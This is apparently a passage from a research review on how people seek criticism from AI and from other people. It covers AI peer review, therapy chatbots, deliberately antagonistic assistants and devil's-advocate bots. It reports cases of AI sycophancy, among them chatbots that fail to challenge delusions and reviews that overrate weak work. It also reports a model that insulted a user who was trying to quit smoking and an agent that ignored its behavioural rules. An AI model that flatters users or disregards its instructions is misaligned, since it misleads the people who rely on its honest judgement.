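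The writers interviewed chose their readers carefully. One showed stories to her brother to learn how they would read to another Indian person, and stories about girlhood to a friend who also wrote about it. Another took one reader's dislike of certain things as a sign that he was on the right track. Writers can interpret such criticism because they know the critic. One interviewee said that writers would have to build up the same knowledge of a machine.

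Talking to a critic can also make a vague objection useful. A friend told one novelist that part of his book felt contrived, and they went through that part together until they found the wording that made it feel that way.

But many of the writers felt that asking someone for comments was an imposition, and one felt comfortable asking only people who wanted her comments in return. They had no relationship to protect with a computer, and one writer expected to feel less self-conscious with a program because she wouldn't be hoping for friendship with it. Gero and colleagues concluded that writers would probably use computers for requests that were too mundane, frequent or worrying to take to a person, before turning to people for support. Computers would then complement human support rather than displace it, but this is a prediction, and most of the interviewees had never used such a tool.

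The writers also wanted encouragement, and they didn't always know whether they were after that or criticism. One said that people often ask for feedback when they want validation, or the other way round. An agreeable assistant could supply the encouragement and leave a friend free to criticise. It could also give only encouragement to a writer who needed criticism, and she might not notice.

Later studies suggest that writers still value human readers. *Making the Write Connections* (2025) found that writers mainly turned to other people when revising, by joining writing groups or asking friends, though many also used AI at that stage. In *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), writing-centre professionals, who help students with their drafts, assessed Writor, an AI tool that comments on a text without rewriting it. They preferred it to other AI tools but rated it below human feedback.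 They have a stake in that ranking because they give human feedback for a living, but they also know better than most what a good session involves.

*Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025) describes a course in which students got comments from both AI and classmates. Most of the eight students who wrote about trusting AI trusted it only partly. One used her classmates' comments to check the AI's suggestions, and became more confident in them when her classmates had made the same points. This check works only if the classmates have formed their own opinions, but the interviews with computing students showed that some pass on ChatGPT's answers to friends who ask for help.

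Writers also preferred agreement in *Reactive Writers* (2026), where people wrote with an assistant that offered suggestions as they went. They were very positive about it when its suggestions matched their own stance, but one participant, whose opinion differed from the assistant's, found the suggestions "rather annoying". This is only indirect evidence about how writers take criticism, because the assistant was proposing text rather than criticising theirs.

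In one small experiment, writers turned from people to AI. Huang, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Inspo*, gave eight creative writers a text editor in which they could request ideas from online workers or from three AI tools, two of which used GPT-3. Most of the writers used it for a week. The human workers received 28.6% of the first quarter of all requests, and between 11% and 13% after that. An even split would have given them 25%, and the researchers had encouraged everyone to use all four sources every day.

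Speed explains a lot of this. Half of the human replies took more than 57 minutes to arrive, while the AI tools typically needed eight or nine seconds. The writers had moved on by the time the human ideas arrived. They typically read them many hours later, and they never read more than a third of them. Yet the writers liked the human touch, and one thought the workers' ideas had been the most helpful of all. Writers seem to have favored the AI tools for their convenience, even when they considered the human help better.

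But these workers were anonymous strangers who supplied plot ideas, and a writer might be much slower to give up a trusted reader. Some of the decline could also have been novelty wearing off, and there was no group with the human workers but without the AI to test this.

None of these studies compares how often writers consult editors, writing groups or tutors now with how often they did before they had AI. Researchers could make this comparison fairly easily, because writing centres keep appointment records and freelance editors send invoices.

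### How lenient AI is towards manuscripts and essays

If writers replace a human reader with an assistant, their loss depends on how good a critic the assistant is. Academic peer review is a good test because several experts comment on each manuscript and some conferences publish the reviews.

Early results were encouraging. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from Nature journals and 1,709 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. For the Nature papers, about 31% of GPT-4's points matched an individual human reviewer's, similar to the overlap between two human reviewers (29%). The overlap fell below 1% when the researchers compared GPT-4's comments with reviews of other papers, so the comments weren't simply generic.

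The researchers also sent GPT-4's comments to 308 scientists who had volunteered a paper of their own. Of these, 57% found the comments helpful, and 82% found them more beneficial than those of at least some human reviewers. The second standard is easy to meet, because the comments only had to be more useful than those of a scientist's worst reviewers.

GPT-4's overlap with a typical reviewer doesn't make it a substitute for one. It raised about 32% of the points three or more reviewers of a Nature paper had made, but only 11% of the points a single reviewer had made. People often ask for another opinion to hear something nobody else has noticed, and GPT-4 was weakest at raising such points. Human reviewers also commented on the research's novelty more than ten times as often as GPT-4 did.

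Researchers have tested newer models on the scores they give as well as their comments. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) asked three such models to review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 on the human reviewers' scale. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third accepted as talks, which go to the most highly rated papers.

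| Median score out of 10 | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude scored the rejected papers and the posters much as people did, but scored the best papers lower. Gemini was more generous throughout. The human reviewers distinguished the papers that earned talks from the posters, but none of the three models did. So a current model isn't necessarily lenient, but a writer who uses a generous one may hear that a weak paper is fairly good.

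*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) points out that the public can usually get only the final version of an accepted ICLR paper, which the authors have revised since the human reviewers read it. The models compared above probably read these improved versions, which makes the severity of GPT-5.4 and Claude more striking. The rejected papers don't have this problem, so the two extra points Gemini gave them look like real leniency.

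AI did much worse in Alharbi's own experiment. He tested two older open-weight models on 165 manuscripts, and their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 however good the papers were. Human averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. He also planted 145 errors in 55 of the manuscripts, such as a figure in the abstract that contradicted the results. The models caught 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when instructed to cross-check the paper.

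A catch rate of 12% is close to the weakest assistant's rate in the worked example. The grant writer's mistake was also a contradiction between two parts of one document. But no human reviewers searched for the planted errors, and busy people might have missed most of them too.

Other comparisons find AI reviewers generous too, though to very different degrees. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted ICLR reviews with strong endorsements such as "highly recommend". They appeared in 94% of reviews by a Llama model (47 of 50), 32% of those by a GPT model (16 of 50) and 23% of those by people (44 of 192). In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), reviews written entirely by AI gave higher scores than human reviews at every level of paper quality. They also rated good papers barely higher than bad ones for soundness, presentation and contribution.

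Telling a model to grade more harshly doesn't solve this. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026), a study of 7,083 ICLR submissions, found that instructions to score lower, combined with historical reference points, brought the AI's average score closest to the human average. But the AI's ranking of the papers then matched the human ranking less closely, so a writer who asks for harsher criticism may get it about the wrong things.

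AI feedback on student work can be too critical or too kind. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) looked at graduate essays by people writing in a second language. The AI assessors always found a problem, while one of the three human assessors named a problem in about 23% of the possible cases and the other two in about 56%. Feedback that always identifies a problem can't show a student when an essay is finished. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found the opposite fault in feedback on statistics exams, where the AI sometimes wrote "Good work" about incorrect answers. The researchers think such praise might encourage students but could also distract them from the correction that follows.

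### AI alongside human reviewers

Conference organisers have also tried using AI to improve human criticism. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering nearly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. For a random half of the reviews, an AI system based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 sent the reviewer private suggestions about an hour after submission. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. The researchers designed it to sharpen the reviewer's own points rather than add new ones.

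One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The system's feedback was that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, so the reviewer asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset instead. The authors couldn't answer the new question just by pointing to a table.

Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That sample was favourable because it included only reviews that incorporated more than 60% of the suggestions.

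Authors also wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers in the AI group, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer answers. Length is a crude measure, but this suggests that authors and reviewers engaged slightly more with each other. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one reviewer in the AI group and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clearer criticism wouldn't necessarily change the acceptance rate, since it can help authors fix a paper or help the organisers see why it fails.

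This is the best experimental evidence in this area that AI can strengthen human criticism. But the AI helped people who had already agreed to criticise, and it can't improve an editor's feedback if the client has stopped sending manuscripts.

A year later, another big AI conference, AAAI-26, added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers that reached full review. The AI gave no scores and replaced no human reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system checked each paper in several stages, with tools for running code and searching the literature, for less than a dollar per paper. The researchers then surveyed authors and committee members and got 5,834 responses, each about one review.

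Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest lead was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought the AI was more likely to overemphasize minor issues. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. People who chose to respond may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't, but the two figures together are a good argument for using both AI and human reviews.

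Even so, only 13.8% of the committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Some may already have reached the same conclusion as the review. But programmers also left most of their AI reviewers' suggestions unused, and finding a fault doesn't help much if nobody acts on it.

### Challenge and repair in therapy

Therapists often deliver unwelcome news by asking questions. If a client says that everyone at work despises her, her therapist will usually take her distress seriously without accepting the claim. He might ask what her colleagues actually did, what else could explain it, and whether she could test the idea by inviting one of them to lunch. A friend might instead say "I'm sure they don't", and a flatterer might agree that her colleagues sound awful.

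If a therapist challenges a client too early, she may feel accused, and if he never does, she keeps a belief that is making her miserable. When he misjudges the timing, she may go quiet, start agreeing with everything, or tell him he doesn't understand her. Therapists call this kind of strain a rupture. To repair it, the therapist brings it up, asks what went wrong and admits his part in it. The client may learn, perhaps for the first time, that she can complain to someone and keep the relationship.

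*Alliance rupture repair* (2018), a meta-analysis by Eubanks, Muran and Safran, pooled 11 studies with 1,314 patients. Patients did better when ruptures with their therapist were repaired, with a correlation of .29. Repair may help patients recover, but patients who are already recovering may also find it easier to make up with their therapist, and the correlation can't separate the two effects.

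Chatbot users can also deal with a rupture by changing how the chatbot responds. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) followed 24 adults who used AI for emotional support at least once a week, using two weeks of diaries and then interviews. One participant wrote that the AI's replies had left them feeling unseen, changed the instructions in the prompt, and reported in the next entry that the new version felt better. Most participants (17) had learned to shape the AI's responses in some way. One explained, "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond."

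Someone who knows what she needs can edit an AI therapist's prompt to get it, which is an advantage over seeing a therapist who doesn't suit her. But a client who can do this never has to find out whether her complaint was fair, or get through an awkward conversation about it. If repairing a rift with a therapist helps partly because it is practice for other relationships, editing a prompt gives her very little practice.

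Half of the participants (12) were concerned about sycophancy, including the risk of coming to depend on something that didn't challenge them. Some thought it was up to them to ask the AI to disagree, which is hard to remember when one is upset and wants comfort. Seventeen valued being able to talk without being judged or having their secrets passed on. A participant could hold both views, because an AI that doesn't judge what people confess is also less likely to tell them things they don't want to hear.

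The diaries also contain evidence for and against displacement. One participant talked to a partner using a method the AI had suggested, and the situation improved. Another described AI as "much more positive than anyone else in my life", and others feared that people would use it instead of engaging with each other. Volpato and colleagues recruited frequent users and excluded anyone taking mental health medication, so their counts don't show how common these experiences are, especially among people in psychiatric treatment.

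### Chatbots in the therapist's role

Volpato and colleagues also cite Anthropic research in which Claude rarely challenged people who came for emotional support, except for safety reasons such as discouraging self-harm. Failing to challenge an ordinary complaint may do little harm in one conversation, but failing to challenge a delusion can be dangerous.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) checks chatbots' replies against standards drawn from the guidelines that therapists follow. One standard is that a therapist shouldn't go along with a delusion. When a message came from someone convinced that they were dead, some chatbots failed to question the belief. The researchers suspect that sycophancy is the cause. Their test used short, extreme messages and models that companies have since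 replaced, so it doesn't show how often a current assistant would fail an ordinary user.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025) reports a test of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers built and supervised specifically for treatment. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group, whose members rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

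A waiting list is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get no treatment, but it can't show what a person would lose by leaving a therapist for a chatbot. The high rating for the bond is also hard to interpret, because clients can feel close to a therapist whether or not the therapist has challenged them.

### People with no therapist to lose

For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is getting no help. Volpato and colleagues cite estimates that at least 70% of people with mental illness worldwide receive no treatment, and list cost, stigma and a shortage of staff among the obstacles. If chatbot users were typical of this population, AI could have replaced existing treatment for at most 30% of them. For the rest, like the Claude users who couldn't reach or afford a professional, even a moderately good assistant could be a clear gain.

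The 30% doesn't cover people who would have found a therapist later. Someone who feels a bit better after talking to a chatbot every night may put off looking for a therapist, and someone who has waited months for an appointment may cancel it. Others may discover through a chatbot that they can talk about what happened to them, and seek treatment sooner. AI might also help a person at one stage, whether before therapy, between sessions or after it ends, and get in the way at another.

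Eleven of the participants in *Generative Confidants* wanted AI to work together with human support. One saw it as a bridge, or a first filter, in places with few psychologists. None of these studies recorded whether chatbot users went on to start, postpone or leave human therapy, so we don't know whether chatbots serve as a bridge to it. A clinic could test this by offering a chatbot to a random half of its waiting list and comparing how many people in each half come to their first appointment.

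## Criticism from machines and assistants designed to disagree

Assistants agree readily because companies trained them on human approval. Companies could train or instruct them to disagree more, but that would help only if people listen when a machine criticizes them. Programmers ignore most of the changes that AI reviewers suggest, though people in other settings have learned quite well from a machine's criticism.

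### How people take criticism from a machine

The best evidence that machine criticism can complement human criticism comes from programming contests. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How AI can make us more receptive to negative feedback* (2024) summarises a study by Tengjian Zou, Gokhan Ertug and Thomas Roulet, who analysed about 1.5 million observations from 988 contests on the website Codeforces between 2010 and 2018. More than 93,000 people took part.

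On Codeforces, an automatic checker runs each contestant's solution and reports whether it contains errors, but the contestant has to work out what they are. Other contestants can also read the solution and earn points by finding a fault in it.

The researchers measured learning by how well contestants did against others in each contest. Contestants who had received more failure messages from the checker learned more from the faults their rivals found. The researchers argue that a failure message reminds people they have something to learn, so they study what other people tell them harder. How much the messages helped depended on how closely related the tasks were.

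The Codeforces checker has little in common with ChatGPT, though an assistant that worked the same way would make people better at using human criticism rather than displace it. The checker catches nearly every error, so contestants trust it, and it never praises bad code. Contestants also have to fix the errors themselves, whereas an assistant that finds a fault usually supplies the fix. Because contestants couldn't stop rivals from reading their code, the study measures how people use criticism, not whether they seek it. People who fail often and keep competing may also be unusually determined to improve.

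In code review, programmers have so far accepted people's suggestions more readily than an AI's, although Cambridge Judge Business School also quotes a prediction that employees would be readier to accept the AI's.

People also seem to feel differently about criticism from a machine. In *Shame or Anger?* (2026), 265 full-time employees in China read a scenario in which either a manager or an AI evaluation system criticized a worker for performing badly. They then rated how much shame and anger the worker would feel, from 1 to 5. They expected more shame after the manager's criticism (3.57, compared with 2.88 for the AI's) and slightly more anger after the AI's (2.25, compared with 2.05 for the manager's).

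The figures of 0.78 and 0.76 that the paper reports as effect sizes are actually standard deviations, and they make the two differences look equally large. Dividing the differences by these standard deviations gives d = 0.89 for shame and 0.27 for anger, so participants thought the machine would cause Chen Yu much less shame but slightly more anger.

The researchers also surveyed 659 employees at nine Chinese companies. Those who reported more criticism from their manager also reported more of a set of 15 constructive habits, one of which was asking colleagues for feedback. Those who reported more criticism from AI reported more defensive habits, such as arranging their work to avoid strain. However, shame correlated with the constructive habits at .86, and anger with the defensive ones at .88. A feeling and a set of habits rarely correlate so strongly, and some people may have ticked high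 numbers throughout. That would weaken the survey's apparent finding that criticism from a manager, unlike criticism from AI, leads people to seek feedback from colleagues.

AX-300 also works for Chen Yu's employer. The grant writer chooses to consult her assistant and can argue with it or close the window, so she has less reason to be angry with it than Chen Yu does with AX-300.

*To learn or not learn from AI?* reports four preregistered experiments with 1,766 people. Participants remembered new insights better after negative feedback from an AI than after negative feedback from a human, while positive feedback worked equally well from either. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in the *Journal of Management Sciences in China*, found that employees performed better after negative feedback from AI than from a human leader. Employees were more likely to think the AI's criticism was meant to improve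 their work, and less likely to think it was meant to hurt them. The AI had a clear advantage over authoritarian leaders and a smaller one over benevolent leaders.

These results fit Kluger and DeNisi's theory that feedback works less well when it draws people's attention to themselves. They also give people a good reason to take their work to a machine instead of a harsh boss. The grant writer has less reason to replace a friend with a machine, provided the friend criticizes kindly.

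### Rude on purpose

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) make the most extreme proposal for an assistant that disagrees. In *Antagonistic AI*, they argue that people sometimes benefit from AI that is dismissive, confrontational or rude. Such an AI might play against the user in a game, argue against the user's ideas, or attack the user's behaviour, appearance or character. They suggest this could toughen people up, give them an emotional release or improve their ideas.

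The researchers first tried antagonistic assistants on themselves. One prompt, "Debbie Downer", made a model harshly criticise every idea it received. One researcher found that this improved their brainstorming and kept using it regularly. Another typed in a personal difficulty and got a flippant reply telling them, roughly, that they had better things to do with their time. The researcher put down the phone and got on with something else. When GPT-4 had responded with its usual sympathy and bulleted suggestions, the same person had stayed in the conversation longer without feeling less distressed.

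In a worse reply, a Llama model told a researcher who brought up quitting smoking that it was a stupid idea and that the researcher probably wasn't serious about it. This combined bad advice with a personal attack, and someone struggling to quit might have believed it.

Cai and colleagues then ran a two-hour workshop in which 17 people invented antagonistic products. One team proposed Holmes.ai, which would step in when someone was about to overspend on takeaway food, and another proposed Tough Love, which would give brutally honest feedback at work. The participants enjoyed themselves, but neither the workshop nor the self-experiments tested whether antagonism helps anyone.

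A more basic problem is that an assistant's objections carry no information if it always objects. In the worked example, 40% of drafts had a serious flaw. If an assistant criticises every draft, the chance that a criticised draft is flawed is still 40%, which the grant writer knew before she asked. Suppose instead that it objects to 80% of flawed drafts and half of sound ones. It then objects to 62% of all drafts (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5), and about 52% of those are flawed (0.32 / 0.62). She would learn something from an objection, but she'd still be wrong to abandon her plan because of it.

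Cai and colleagues say that people must agree to antagonism in advance, that the system should take account of their state of mind, and that a role-play or an explained purpose should frame the rudeness. Consent is necessary if software will insult people, but it also means that only those who already want criticism will get it. A writer who is certain that her application is excellent is unlikely to look for a setting that makes the assistant criticize it. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of the people choosing among three chatbots picked the one that took their side.

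### Criticism beside the answer

A gentler design gives every user criticism without insults. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024), Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research argues that AI should act as a "provocateur" that criticises people's work and offers alternatives, and that people should treat its criticisms as fallible prompts for thought. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) describes the danger he has in mind, that people will stop thinking critically and accept whatever the AI produces. It also presents a prototype that builds criticism into the AI's output.

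*It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested these short criticisms, which it calls provocations, on 24 spreadsheet users. Some participants shortlisted local charities for grants, aiming to prioritise children. Others picked films for a family night of bad movies. An AI suggested criteria, such as how much money a charity had asked for. Half of the participants also saw a box under each criterion that described its weaknesses in a sentence or two, for example that a larger grant might not do more good.

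People who saw the provocations chose more varied shortlists. On a scale where 1 means two people chose identical lists, the median similarity for charities was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without, and for films it was 0.55 with provocations and 0.77 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The provocations also had no significant effect on how often people reflected aloud, their scores for reflective thinking or how much they trusted the system.

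With 12 people in each group, though, a study can reliably detect only very large effects, of about d = 1.2 or more. The researchers relied mostly on what participants said as they worked, which showed signs of critical thinking. Whether a provocation helped depended partly on how urgent and important the task was, how much the person knew about it and whether the criticism pointed to something they could do. For example, someone who wants to start a film before the children's bedtime has little use for a warning about critics' ratings.

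The provocations were also criticisms of the AI's suggestions, not the user's. That should make them easier to accept, but it limits what they can replace, because a friend who reads the grant application criticises the writer's own plan.

Other designs make people think before they accept an answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing" designs, such as asking people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's. These designs made users less likely to follow wrong advice, but users gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. A company that watches its user ratings would be tempted to remove those designs.

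To test whether such a design improves judgement, researchers have to include both good and bad advice. If all the advice were bad, someone who rejected everything would appear to be thinking carefully. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment in which students received eight AI suggestions about their own written proposals, four sound and four flawed. One group of 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another 65 also had to explain each decision in writing.

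More questioning isn't always better either. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which young adults thought about their careers by either talking to an AI agent or answering the same questions in a journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their plans. The journal presented each decision once, whereas the agent raised it again whenever someone hesitated. The researchers suspect this pressure caused the doubt but haven't tested this. Some participants may have had good reason to doubt their plans, but being worn down by repetition is a bad way to find that out.

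The researchers also checked how well the agent had followed its instructions in all 17,930 turns of conversation. With both prompts they tried, the agent followed only rules that someone could check, and none of the rules about how to behave. So a developer who writes "challenge the user, but gently" can't assume that the agent will do either.

### An artificial devil's advocate

People in groups often go along with the majority to avoid an argument, much as an agreeable assistant goes along with its user. A traditional remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, whatever they privately think. The job is unpleasant, so several teams have given it to a chatbot.

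*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 350 people in 120 small groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a program that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. In most groups, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 also took part. Depending on the group, it argued against either the program's prediction or the majority, and either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

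Of the four versions, only the one that argued against the program throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no chatbot, and that result was borderline (p = 0.047). With four versions to compare, there was almost a one in five chance that at least one would look this good by luck.

The program gave the right answer in about 56% of the test cases on average, so a chatbot that always argued against it opposed the right answer more often than not. It may still have helped by making people check their reasoning, since groups with this version wrote about 200 more words than groups without a chatbot.

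But people in those groups also rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.82 out of 5 compared with 4.41 in groups without a chatbot (roughly d = 0.7). They may have noticed real weaknesses in what their teammates said, or the constant arguing may have put them in a worse mood. In the older research, perceived value was one of the better predictors of feedback seeking. If an artificial critic had the same effect in an office, it could improve a team's decisions while making colleagues seem less worth asking for feedback.

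Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". They nudged the junior towards an option the seniors didn't favour, which gave the junior good reason to keep quiet. In one version, a chatbot joined the discussion after every eight messages with a counterargument, usually in the form of a question. Juniors were much happier with these discussions than with ones that had no chatbot (4.92 compared with 3.79). One junior said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out.

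In another version, the junior could also send objections to the chatbot privately. The chatbot reworded them and posted them as its own, so nobody could tell which ones came from a person. Juniors rated how safe they felt at 3.17, down from 4.25 without a chatbot, although the researchers had expected this version to make them feel safer. Juniors' satisfaction also fell, to 2.92. They watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

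The experiment had only 24 juniors, so the exact figures could easily be off. The second version still shows a risk that the other designs don't. A colleague's sincere objection lost its force because it seemed to come from a machine. In Cheng's Study 2b, labelling advice as human or AI made no significant difference to its influence, but those participants were alone, reading about a quarrel. In a group, people can ignore a chatbot without offending anyone, whereas they have to ignore a junior who objects directly to the junior's face.

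Neither version changed the groups' decisions much, and some juniors wondered whether the chatbot was worth the effort. A junior in an earlier study by the same team, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), said it would be better to save the energy if the outcome would be the same. The team hypothesizes that moderate challenge improves decisions, which pleases people and keeps them using the tool, while too much tires them and leads them to switch it off. This fits what people did with chatbots that challenged them individually. Hall and Hart's participants felt they had learned more from the challenging chatbot but were keener to go back to the validating one.

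Limiting what a devil's advocate can object to can make it less tiresome. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt for a study of groups choosing between job applicants. It has the model identify the group's favourite, pick a rival and present that rival's strengths in at most 75 words. The model may not invent facts or judge which qualities matter most. These rules should prevent many bad objections, but they also prevent the very useful objection that the group is judging people on the wrong things.

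### Sincere and role-played dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, thinks devil's advocates have a deeper problem. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes two experiments on whether role-played disagreement works as well as real disagreement.

In the first experiment, four people sat at computers separated by partitions and discussed how much money an injured person should receive. Nemeth's team knew from earlier tests that everyone would favour a small sum. Each participant saw only scripted messages from the other three. In some groups, one of those three argued for a large sum. The arguments were always the same, but some participants believed they were the person's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

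Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view.

The second experiment used a management problem and compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one devil's advocate disagreed with the position she was arguing and that another believed it, but they didn't know what the third thought. Only the sincere dissenter led people to come up with more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate who believed her position had no significant effect, although she gave the same arguments as the sincere dissenter and differed only in having been asked to give them.

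Nemeth's explanation is that you can't persuade a person who is playing a part, so you don't engage with them in the same way. She also says in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that someone who truly believes something different stimulates your own thinking.

This seems to count against assistants that are instructed to disagree. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a language model could avoid the problem by presenting genuine opposing views. But their chatbot was instructed to oppose whatever the program or the majority had chosen, and participants knew it was playing devil's advocate. Some stopped answering when it repeated itself.

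However, the "sincere" dissenters in Nemeth's experiments were also following a script, so their effect depended on why participants thought they disagreed, not on what they actually believed. The same could be true of AI, whether or not a model can be sincere. A writer who clicks a button marked "be harsh" can dismiss the harsh comments because she asked for them. If she asks an ordinary assistant what it thinks of her application and it replies that the budget doesn't cover the plan, she can't dismiss the criticism for that reason.

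On this reading, an assistant that objects only when it finds something wrong should make people think harder than one with a devil's advocate mode. The experiments on artificial devil's advocates can't confirm this, because their chatbots were always told to object. Researchers could adapt Nemeth's method by showing everyone the same criticism and varying only whether it seems to come from a person, an assistant giving its ordinary assessment, or an assistant in devil's advocate mode.

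Sincerity also matters more for some criticisms than for others. The grant writer can check the salary line herself, so it doesn't matter why a critic questioned it. But she can't look up whether her project is worth funding, so if a critic says it isn't, she'll want to know whether the critic means it.

### Questions instead of statements

If role-play is the problem, it would be better to make the assistant's ordinary answers less agreeable. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found a simple way to do this. The team, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, started with 40 questions that have no clear answer, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They rewrote each as statements with different degrees of confidence, from a plain assertion to "I am convinced that...". They gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two AI graders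 scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

Answers to questions scored close to zero, while answers to statements scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale. The models agreed more when the user sounded more certain, and "I believe" produced more agreement than "the user believes". This is unfortunate because people who are certain of something wrong most need to hear an objection.

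The researchers then had a model rewrite each statement as a question before answering it. The table shows the results on their statistical model's scale, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

| What happened to the user's statement | Sycophancy estimate |
|---|---|
| The model answered it as it was | 1.13 |
| The model had instructions not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
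| A separate model turned it into a question first | −0.55 |

Rewriting the statement worked better than telling the model not to flatter. The largest effect came when the answering model received only the question, without the user's opinion.

The result is a little less impressive because the questions were neutral. The graders were looking for things like excessive agreement and flattery, and a neutral question gives a model very little to agree with. The answers may have been less personal rather than better. The questions also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models caught more mistakes. No human users took part.

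The big advantage of rewriting over a challenging mode is that people don't have to switch it on. A company could build it into an assistant for everyone, including the writer who is sure that her application is excellent. Users can also rewrite their own prompts. For example, "Does this budget cover everything in the plan?" is a better prompt than "I'm really happy with this budget, what do you think?" But a user has to be open to doubt before she will think of asking the better question.

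### If the artificial critic is good

If these designs succeed and assistants become good critics, they might displace human critics more thoroughly than flattering assistants do, because people would be right to rely on them. In the worked example, once the assistant caught 80% of flaws, the grant writer did best without consulting her friend.

A critical assistant that is only fairly good could instead give her more reason to ask the friend. Suppose it objects to 80% of flawed drafts and half of sound ones, and it objects to hers. If she can't tell whether the objection is fair, the chance of a flaw is now about 52%. Asking the friend is then worth 0.516 × 70 − 15, or about 21, compared with 13 before she used an assistant. She can ask him whether the objection is fair, but she would have had less reason to ask him anything if the assistant had approved the draft.

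This depends on her taking the doubt to a person. She could instead ask the assistant whether its objection was fair, and it might well back down after a little pushback. An assistant could make her more likely to consult a person by suggesting whom to ask. In a made-up example from Drosos and colleagues, a grant officer reads a provocation about detailed proposals, realises that she knows nothing about the charities' past work and decides to contact them.

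*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tests whether reflecting with an AI improves later discussion between people. Before a group discussion, some participants think through their views in a dialogue with an AI, some follow written instructions for reflecting alone, and some do neither. The researchers then score the quality of the discussion. This is a better test of complementarity than asking whether participants liked the AI, because it measures how they treat each other afterwards. A similar experiment could let participants choose whether to join the discussion, which would also show whether the AI made them more willing to face disagreement.

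Even a very good artificial critic would not provide everything Perry values in friction between people. It could correctly tell a man that his joke about his sister was unkind, but he would still have to talk to her.

### Rules on flattery and human contact

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models appear in most of these experiments, publish documents describing how their assistants should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should not be sycophantic and should give constructive criticism when people ask for comments on their work. In October 2025 the company added a section on respecting people's ties to the wider world, which applies even when someone sees the assistant as a companion. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out flattery and says Claude shouldn't encourage reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude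 for emotional support, Claude may provide it but should also care whether the person has other support.

The companies' models don't always meet these aims. Anthropic was still finding sycophancy in some of Claude's conversations a few months after it published the constitution, though its classifier gives the company a way to check whether Claude follows the rule.

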